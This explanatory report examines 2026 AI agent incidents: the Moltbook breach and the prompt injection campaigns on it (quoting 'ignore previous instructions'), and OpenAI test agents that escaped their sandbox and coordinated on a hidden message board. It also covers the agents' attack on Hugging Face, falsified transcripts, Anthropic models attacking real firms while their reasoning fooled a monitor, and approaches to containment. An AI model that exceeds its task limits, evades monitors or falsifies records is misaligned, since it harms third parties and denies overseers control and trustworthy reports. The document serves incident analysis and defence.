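*Form Without Function* concludes that hard limits work and that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist, but the evidence is mixed. New agents were allowed three posts on their first day, yet they averaged 3.57 after the limit came in, so it was not strictly enforced. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts became rarer too. The researchers attribute the large drop in March to a new line telling agents not to post just because it had been a while. That line is also advice, though it may have worked because it was in the file that agents execute.

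Even so, Moltbook was close to being a rule-maker, because it could change what thousands of agents did by editing one file. An intruder who took over the file could do the same, and would reach most of the agents within half an hour. On the busiest day in the data, 33,790 agents were active.

### The open database and the missing check

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. The database contained every agent's API key, the credential an agent uses to post. Gizmodo credits the hacker Jameson O'Reilly with finding the fault. The security company Wiz also found it, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports full read and write access to the platform's data, including 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data,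 API Keys and More* reports that the access came through a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser.

This kind of mistake was not new. Schlicht said he hadn't written a line of the site's code and had directed an AI assistant to build it.

Wiz alerted Moltbook immediately, and Moltbook closed the hole within hours, but bringing the agents back took longer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, and cancelled all the old keys, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged the breach in its public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), mentions over 25,000 affected accounts. An AI system wrote that summary, so Wiz's first-hand figures are more reliable.

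Moltbook also had no way to check whether a poster was an agent. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz, who concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The exposed data showed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

*Form Without Function* contradicts this. It counts 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent, and concludes that there were no bot farms. *MoltGraph* (2026), another data set, supports the count. Schlicht's own account was linked to 2,328 agents, many of them for maintenance and testing, but no other account was linked to more than four. But counting X accounts is a poor way to count people. Of the linked accounts, 71% had neither a picture nor a description, and the median number of followers was zero. One person can open many such accounts, and the count omits agents without a linked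 account. It therefore doesn't show that there were no bot farms, and other studies found clear signs of them.

In February Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a maths puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person. A spammer can pass the puzzle to a language model and use a script to submit the answer. The check therefore proves at most that a model solved the puzzle, not who decided to post.

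### Malicious add-ons and unprotected machines

A stolen Moltbook key lets an attacker post under an agent's name, but a malicious add-on is more serious because it runs on the owner's computer. In late January, researchers at Cisco tested a third-party OpenClaw add-on and found that it sent data to an outside party and injected instructions into the agent without the user noticing. They also criticised the weak vetting in OpenClaw's marketplace.

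Attackers used Moltbook to advertise to agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) collected posts that tried to get agents to install things. One offered a "skill" that downloaded an unknown file into the folder where the agent loads its add-ons from. Another, a guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov", installed malware that stole the agent's keys and added the machine to a botnet, a group of machines under an attacker's control. A third promised free use of a Claude model through a server that could have read everything the agent sent. Almost half of the 971,325 links in the *Form Without Function* data led to ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace. Most of the links on Moltbook were in comments and look like automated spam, but that doesn't mean the add-ons are malicious.

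The weak points were on the owners' machines, and the operators in the AgentWorm survey had left the protective controls off, so patching one database could not solve this problem. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, seven months after Cisco's warning. The new version was easier to install but still left the sandbox off by default and stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

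### What attackers tried on Moltbook

The most detailed count of attacks comes from Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*. They used a public archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents, from the site's first nine days, and searched it for words and patterns typical of attacks. They found 15,915 instances. Of these, 61.5% were what they call API injection and 31.9% were social engineering, which works by persuading the target. Only 3.7% were prompt injection.

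The last figure is weak evidence that prompt injection was rare on Moltbook, because the study's categories are narrower than the usual meaning of the term. Zhang, Mei and colleagues count hidden instructions separately, including a post with invisible text that tested which agents would obey it by replying with the word "pineapple". Their other scan of the same archive found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That is nearly nine times the roughly 590 instances in the prompt injection category.

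Their claim that social engineering was the most consequential attack has a similar problem, because it rests largely on votes. Attack posts scored 309 on average, compared with 51 for other posts, and the four highest-scoring posts all urged agents to free themselves from human control or something like it. One of the four scored 730,718, about 27 votes for every agent in the data set. There were at most 15,915 attack posts, so these four must account for more than half of the total attack-post score. Three of them came from accounts that each made at least 19,000 comments in nine days. Another post on the site described a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it.

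Replies are better evidence of how agents reacted. About 17% of responses to attacks discussed them as philosophy, 7.5% warned against them or reported them, and 4.9% complied. The archive can't show whether agents that complied in a comment also carried out the instruction on their owners' computers.

10a Labs studied 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days, using a language model to sort them and experts to check a sample. It classified 18.28% as harmful, but most of those were "manipulative", the category on which the experts and the model disagreed most often. Explicitly malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal credentials, made up 1.48%.

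10a Labs also identified two campaigns on 31 January, both from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The first produced 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them in one minute. The second produced 1,884 friendly greetings that contained a prompt injection, a fake system message with instructions for agents to upvote and follow. 10a Labs thinks one human operator probably ran both campaigns with a script. If so, that person was responsible for about 17% of the harmful posts in the study.

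Other agents did little to discourage harmful content. In the *Form Without Function* data, ten accounts produced a fifth of all toxic, manipulative and malicious content, and received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. On a human forum, users and moderators would normally bury such accounts. Moltbook agents could also downvote, but hardly any did so to bury harmful accounts.

### Agents acting alone, or people behind them

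Li tried to measure how many agents were acting by themselves. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) for each agent:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent's gaps are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, its CoV is about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a CoV well above 1. Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1 and 29.9% were in between. He also traced six of the phenomena that made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent.

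The method probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent checks in at perfectly regular intervals but posts at only a fraction p of its check-ins, chosen at random. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). If it posts at half of its check-ins, the CoV is 0.71, which Li would count as unclear. Li would classify it as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of them.

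Random skipping alone doesn't normally push the CoV above 1. But the 44-hour shutdown and the switch to half-hourly check-ins both happened during Li's two weeks, and either could make a regular agent look erratic, as could a technical fault. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports that some of its agents' sessions had to be restarted by hand, although the agents were writing the posts.

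Li's main check on the method used the site's shutdown. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (or 54.8%, by his main count). Somebody had to reconnect those agents, so this shows that their owners were attentive, but not that they were dictating posts. Two further checks, based on the content of posts and on the owners' X profiles, found no relationship with timing.

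Like Li, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found evidence of heavy human involvement. Activity peaked during American and European business hours, and 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. In the largest operation, 136 agent names posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with less than a second between comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

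### Whether agents influenced one another

If Moltbook is an early agent society, its members should affect each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tests this in two ways, first by checking whether agents learn from votes. The researchers divided each agent's posts into batches of about ten and compared the highest-scoring 30% of each batch with the lowest-scoring 30%. An agent that responded to approval would make its next batch more like the high-scoring posts. The agents didn't do this, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

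In the second test, the researchers checked whether an agent's own posts became more similar in meaning to a post after the agent commented on it. They compared that post with about 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment and 20 from after. On average, similarity did not increase, and the result was close to that for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on.

The conversation in the nine-day archive was largely automatic. Only 4.1% of agent pairs had replied to each other in both directions, and half of all posts with comments got their first comment within 16 seconds.

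*MoltGraph* reports that comments often trigger rapid action by other agents, which seems to conflict with the socialisation study. Both findings can be true, because that study measures lasting changes in what agents write about, and an agent may react to a comment at once and then carry on as before. For security, the immediate reaction matters more. An agent that reads a malicious instruction, leaks its owner's password and goes back to posting on its usual topics would show no sign of influence in the socialisation study.

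The evidence suggests that people ran most of the conspicuous activity on Moltbook, a site with ordinary security faults. There is much less support for the view of some observers that it was the beginning of an ungoverned agent society, or for Elon Musk's description of it as "the very early stages of the singularity". The human role doesn't remove the risk because, as 10a Labs points out, a malicious instruction is just as dangerous whether a person or an agent posted it. Moltbook was unusual because so many agents with access to private accounts regularly fetched text from strangers, and their owners may not have been watching.

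### How Meta and governments responded

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought the team into its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A spokesperson said the purchase would create new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. The large data sets described above all end by 9 March, so they can't show whether Moltbook has become safer under its new owner. Meta is at least a large, identifiable company that regulators have dealt with before.

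The clearest government action came in March, when Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, including on office computers. They cited the risk that agents would leak or delete data, and also mentioned excessive energy use. At the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology hubs announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw. Microsoft was similarly ambivalent. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

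A ban on running OpenClaw on office computers protects the organisations that obey it, and is a reasonable precaution while the sandbox is off by default. It doesn't affect the agents that other people run, or what those agents may send to a ministry or bank.

### Whether Moltbook was a governance crisis

The database breach meets at most one of the four conditions for a governance crisis. It exposed the credentials of thousands of unrelated operators, so the harm could spread from one organisation to others. But Moltbook could examine its own database, shut the site and cancel every key. The breach was serious, but Moltbook was clearly responsible for fixing it and acted quickly once somebody else had found the problem.

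The exposed database may also have been a near miss for something worse. While it was open, an attacker could have posted instructions under the name of any popular agent, and thousands of other agents would have read them at their next check-in. If some had obeyed and passed the instructions on by email or chat, closing Moltbook would not have been enough, just as withdrawing the poisoned tool would not have been. Moltbook can't monitor its users' computers, and the OpenClaw Foundation can publish a fix but can't make every operator use it. Such an attack could meet the second and third conditions, and probably the fourth, since neither body has authority over the other or over the operators.

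There is no good evidence that agents obeyed the malicious instructions on Moltbook. 10a Labs counted the instructions that agents could have read but did not try to measure how many agents obeyed them. That would require records from the operators' machines, but the Moltbook archives contain only what agents posted.

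## Detecting an incident and establishing what happened

Investigators had much better evidence about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face than the Moltbook archives provide, because Hugging Face kept detailed logs and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and written reasoning. Even so, nobody knew whose agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

An investigator has five questions to answer:

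1. Which agents acted?
2. On whose behalf did they act?
3. Which credentials did they use?
4. Whom did they act against?
5. Which records are reliable?

A victim usually has to start in the middle of the list. It can see its own damaged systems and the accounts the intruding agents used, and has to work out from these whose agents they were.

### How the attack came to light

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others, but they all downloaded software from the same internal package server. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for each other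 on this server. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack had a long prehistory inside OpenAI. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board |
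| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents that are misusing the server. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the server down. Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
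| 10 July | An agent finds the credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract credentials from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon are running their own commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
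| 19 July | An alert about its own systems prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine signals. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 logged events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because the safeguards on the commercial models it used blocked requests full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent outside the company during the analysis. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such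 a model ready before an incident.

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after its agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, and it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. They had the server repaired and let the tests restart, which would have been reasonable if a faulty server had been the only problem. But the research model had been in training while agents had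 an unintended message board and internet access, and its agents had both again within about a day of the restart.

### Which agents acted, and for whom

From the outside, Hugging Face saw thousands of actions coming from many short-lived sandboxes. It considered two explanations: someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, or someone was using a freely downloadable model that had none. It did not mention the possibility that an AI company was testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

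OpenAI's records established which models were involved. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly released.

Telling individual agents apart was harder. The agents chose their own names, and for a while the investigators mistook one name, PHASEONE, for a phase of a project. The first agent to use that name had started the message board. It later passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger computing budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that came from the successor, sometimes through several other agents.

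OpenAI had developed and operated the agents, and there was no outside attacker, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in the target, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. According to METR, agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but METR's agreement with the company did not cover that question.

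Accounts of the motive changed as more evidence emerged. In late July Fortune reported that the models had been looking for answers to pass the test. METR found that they already had a way to work out the answers. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw, and agents given those tasks expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained any other way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI was not running the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented it.

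### Credentials and victims

The first credentials used in the attack belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally made them public. OpenAI counts 14, while METR mentions two. A victim that looked no further than the names on those accounts would have blamed people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents later took more powerful credentials from Hugging Face's own servers, including some for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

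These stolen credentials also connected the two investigations. The agents had stored files in someone else's account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident, and had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server while investigating. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records, because Hugging Face did not know whose server it was and OpenAI did not know the credentials had been used in a break-in.

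Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was smaller. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. The agents also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

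On 13 July an agent altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or published packages. Many other organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so if an agent had added something harmful to a popular package, the failure could have spread to users as it did from the poisoned tool in the hypothetical case.

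### How far to trust the records

METR worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board in the week of the attack. The transcripts did not include a time for each action, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could supply exact times.

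There was much less evidence about the earlier period. OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, and the new board didn't have the old board's messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the change. By the time OpenAI copied the new board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server and could perhaps have edited the board. METR thinks this unlikely but can't rule it out. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

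Records kept by different organisations are the best check on each other. For example, OpenAI's transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents had extensive access to Hugging Face's systems too, so its logs are also open to doubt. But altering both sets of records so that they still matched would have been much harder.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down but does not know what. With those agents stopped, the attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it, and it could have gone much further if they had kept running.

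### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

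OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it had an interest in not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

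The agreement limited METR to examining how the models behaved. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR's report therefore cannot confirm that OpenAI has identified every victim. The public has to rely on the companies involved and on CrowdStrike, a security firm that was working for OpenAI's side, for that confirmation.

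METR also could not study how training had produced the behaviour. In a separate proposal described by The Decoder, METR says independent investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the research model either, because the company had deactivated it, so they could read what its agents did but not test what the agents would have done under different instructions.

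The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and, as with Doug and Mira, agents that run on the same model are a weak check on each other. The analysing agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, and the agent summarising the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR found no case in which the analysing agents lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

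### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said that there was no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises. The results were quite different in the three incidents:

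- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target with the same name as a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It carried on even after its reasoning had identified the system as real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
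- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had not noticed any of this before the review, and neither had the two victims it managed to reach by 30 July, so these breaches could easily have stayed unknown.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in a further set of runs with internet access, which it discovered while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

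METR is to investigate these incidents too, on broader terms than at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to find out what they can do. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, and according to Cyber Daily it began investigating within an hour.

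In ten of the 122 runs AISI had made since 25 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to a passage from its technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

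"Unsanctioned" here means only that nobody had approved the actions. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents were not breaking a stated rule.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke out of a closed environment | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | AISI gave them access |
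| Who noticed first | The victim | Anthropic, in a later search | AISI, during the tests |
| Time before the operator noticed | Over eight days | Up to about seven months | Three days at most |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials, code and data | Stolen credentials and data, and malware on 15 systems | None |

### Why these figures are not failure rates

Anthropic's first review found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122, or about one in twelve. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, although Mythos 5 was responsible for incidents in both. This suggests that the two figures measure different things.

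AISI's 122 runs were all attempts at hacking challenges with an open connection. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and may include many in which it never had the chance or a reason to try. AISI counted attempts that failed, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Anthropic's count is a minimum, because its search missed at least one incident.

The runs are not independent either, because four of Anthropic's six were the same exercise with the same confusing company name. The total might have been two if that exercise had used another name, or about ten if Anthropic had run it twice as often with no change in the model.

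These figures do not show how often an agent that a company buys will attack a third party. Estimating that would require counting the harmful actions in a random sample of ordinary sessions with the usual safeguards on. These tests differed from ordinary use in the two most important respects, because the agents' task was to break into something and the developers' cybersecurity safeguards were off. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI itself drew attention to the testing conditions.

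The safeguards would probably have made a large difference. Anthropic tested its own and found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. METR thinks OpenAI's safeguards would likely have stopped many of the actions against Hugging Face, though it didn't test this. But Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persistently described the real internet as a simulation.

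The figures are still a warning about capable models run without those safeguards, including those run by other testers and by criminals who remove the safeguards on purpose.

### Rogue agents or careless operators

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* is typical of how the press described these events. The word "rogue" suggests that the agents escaped their operators' control. Critics of the word say that the operators built poor test environments and that the agents did roughly what such environments encourage.

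A good deal of evidence supports the critics. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises from one supplier, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem in the test supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them all. OpenAI had let agents share one credential for its package server, and it restarted its tests days after finding that server compromised. Schneier, a security expert, compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that got loose and disrupted much of the early internet, and asks why the authorities aren't prosecuting OpenAI.

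No one found agents with a secret agenda either. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

Poor engineering does not explain everything. In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that argument after re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but changed its behavior little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the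 model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The research model that stopped by itself is also less reassuring than it first seemed, because it kept attacking in most re-runs.

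AISI's tests help separate the two explanations. The agents had open internet access in all 122 runs, yet in 112 of them they took no unsanctioned action that AISI found, so access alone does not explain what agents did in the other ten. At OpenAI, the agents had to create the opportunity themselves by getting around the company's controls. They were cut off when OpenAI rebuilt the server, but they got around the new controls as well. "Careless operator" fairly describes the missed alerts but does not fully account for the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI itself calls misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

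"Control incident", the term in the US guidance of October 2026, is more useful than "rogue" because it doesn't require judging anyone's intentions or competence. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, since nobody instructed it and the agents broke the limits on their task. It is debatable whether the agents in the other cases broke any limits, because Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems were off limits and AISI's did not say which actions were. Operators who want to recognise a control incident have to write the limits down beforehand.

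Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who suspected the attack was a publicity stunt to show off the models' power, which is hard to reconcile with this order of events.

### How many incidents there have been

These disclosures add up to six incidents: one at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and one at AISI. The total depends heavily on what is counted. OpenAI's incident involved about 700 agent runs, Anthropic's four involved seven in total, and AISI's involved ten. OpenAI's incident count would also rise if the agents' unauthorised internet access in May and their takeover of the package server in June were treated as separate incidents.

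The count for the industry as a whole is certainly higher than six. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and METR notes that agents from other companies have done so too. However, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after the first two announcements that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Both came from companies testing their models' ability to hack, where one would expect to find such incidents first.

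The incident count also depends on how hard each company looks. Anthropic's count rose from three to four only because it was collecting records for someone else. It then searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as before. A company that has reported no incidents may have well-controlled agents, or it may not have searched its records.

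## Containing a failure that crosses organisations

Responders usually have to contain a failure before anyone knows what caused it. Hugging Face locked the intruding agents out on 13 July 2026, a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's. Responders can stop the agents, revoke their credentials, cut network links or isolate a whole organisation. Each of these measures does some damage itself, and one company usually can't take them all.

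### What a delay costs

Suppose an instruction is spreading through a network and the number of affected agents doubles every 30 minutes. A three-hour delay allows six doublings, so ten affected agents would become 640. A six-hour delay allows 12 doublings, so ten would become 40,960, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations in April 2026.

The rate is only illustrative. It would apply if agents fetched messages every half hour, as Moltbook's did, and each affected agent compromised one more at every check-in. In practice, growth would slow as fewer agents remained for the instruction to compromise.

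If the number of affected agents doubles every half hour, it doubles during each approval that takes that long, and a six-hour delay multiplies it by 4,096. If operators limit how often agents can exchange messages and the doubling time rises to an hour, the same delay multiplies it by 64. Such a limit is useful when nobody is yet sure enough to order a full stop. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports.

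### Stopping the agents

An agent's operator can end the program that runs it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also stop the agent by refusing requests from the operator's account. Neither can stop an agent that a stranger runs on a downloaded model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that when an agent comes inside business software, it's often unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop it. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet.

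Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt those systems. That would help when a developer's own systems misbehave, but it leaves open who decides to halt a system and what happens to everyone who depends on it.

Saul (2026) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that stopping an agent can do more damage than the attacker did. He draws on his work leading the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers during incidents. Killing an agent can leave inconsistent data in the systems that rely on it, and rolling back a model can break the services built on top. In the server purchase, the buyer might stop its agent just after the supplier accepts the order and before the agent records it. The buyer would then owe money for servers it doesn't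 know it has bought. Saul advises companies to work out beforehand what each agent does for the business, how they could contain it, what losses each option would cause, and who may accept those losses.

An order to stop may also fail. A model's agreement to stop is of little use if its tools still respond to it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have no access left and have stopped acting. It recommends including agents that work as a team. This is sensible because one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack passed its notes to a successor, which continued to hand out work.

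The security company Check Point regards the kill switch as a last resort. According to ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the company would stop a hijacked agent at once and automatically. For overeager agents, which it considers much more common, it would rather block the dangerous action and offer a safe alternative. In Check Point's own laboratory tests, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no protection. Check Point also warns that people will find ways around a safeguard that interrupts their work too often.

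### Revoking credentials

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its credentials. Only the organisation that issued a credential can be sure of cancelling it. If an attacker has stolen the token that the supplier issued to the buyer's purchasing agent, the supplier can revoke it immediately, while the buyer may only be able to ask the supplier to revoke it.

Revoking an agent's credential also stops everything else that uses it. Companies often don't know what else will stop, because AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. Saul wants every such credential to have a human owner and a tested plan for revoking it. Revoking many credentials at once is especially disruptive. When this happened on Moltbook, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

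The responder also has to look for access that the agent created for itself. The agent may have registered a new application, left instructions for other agents or changed a code library. Another agent that later reads those instructions can restart the failure using its own valid credentials.

### Cutting network links

Whoever runs a network can block its connections. Inside a company, that is the IT department, and elsewhere it may be a cloud provider or the operator of a shared server. Blocking a connection also stops the legitimate work that depends on it. Security updates and monitoring data may also travel over that connection, so blocking it hastily can leave responders unable to see what is happening.

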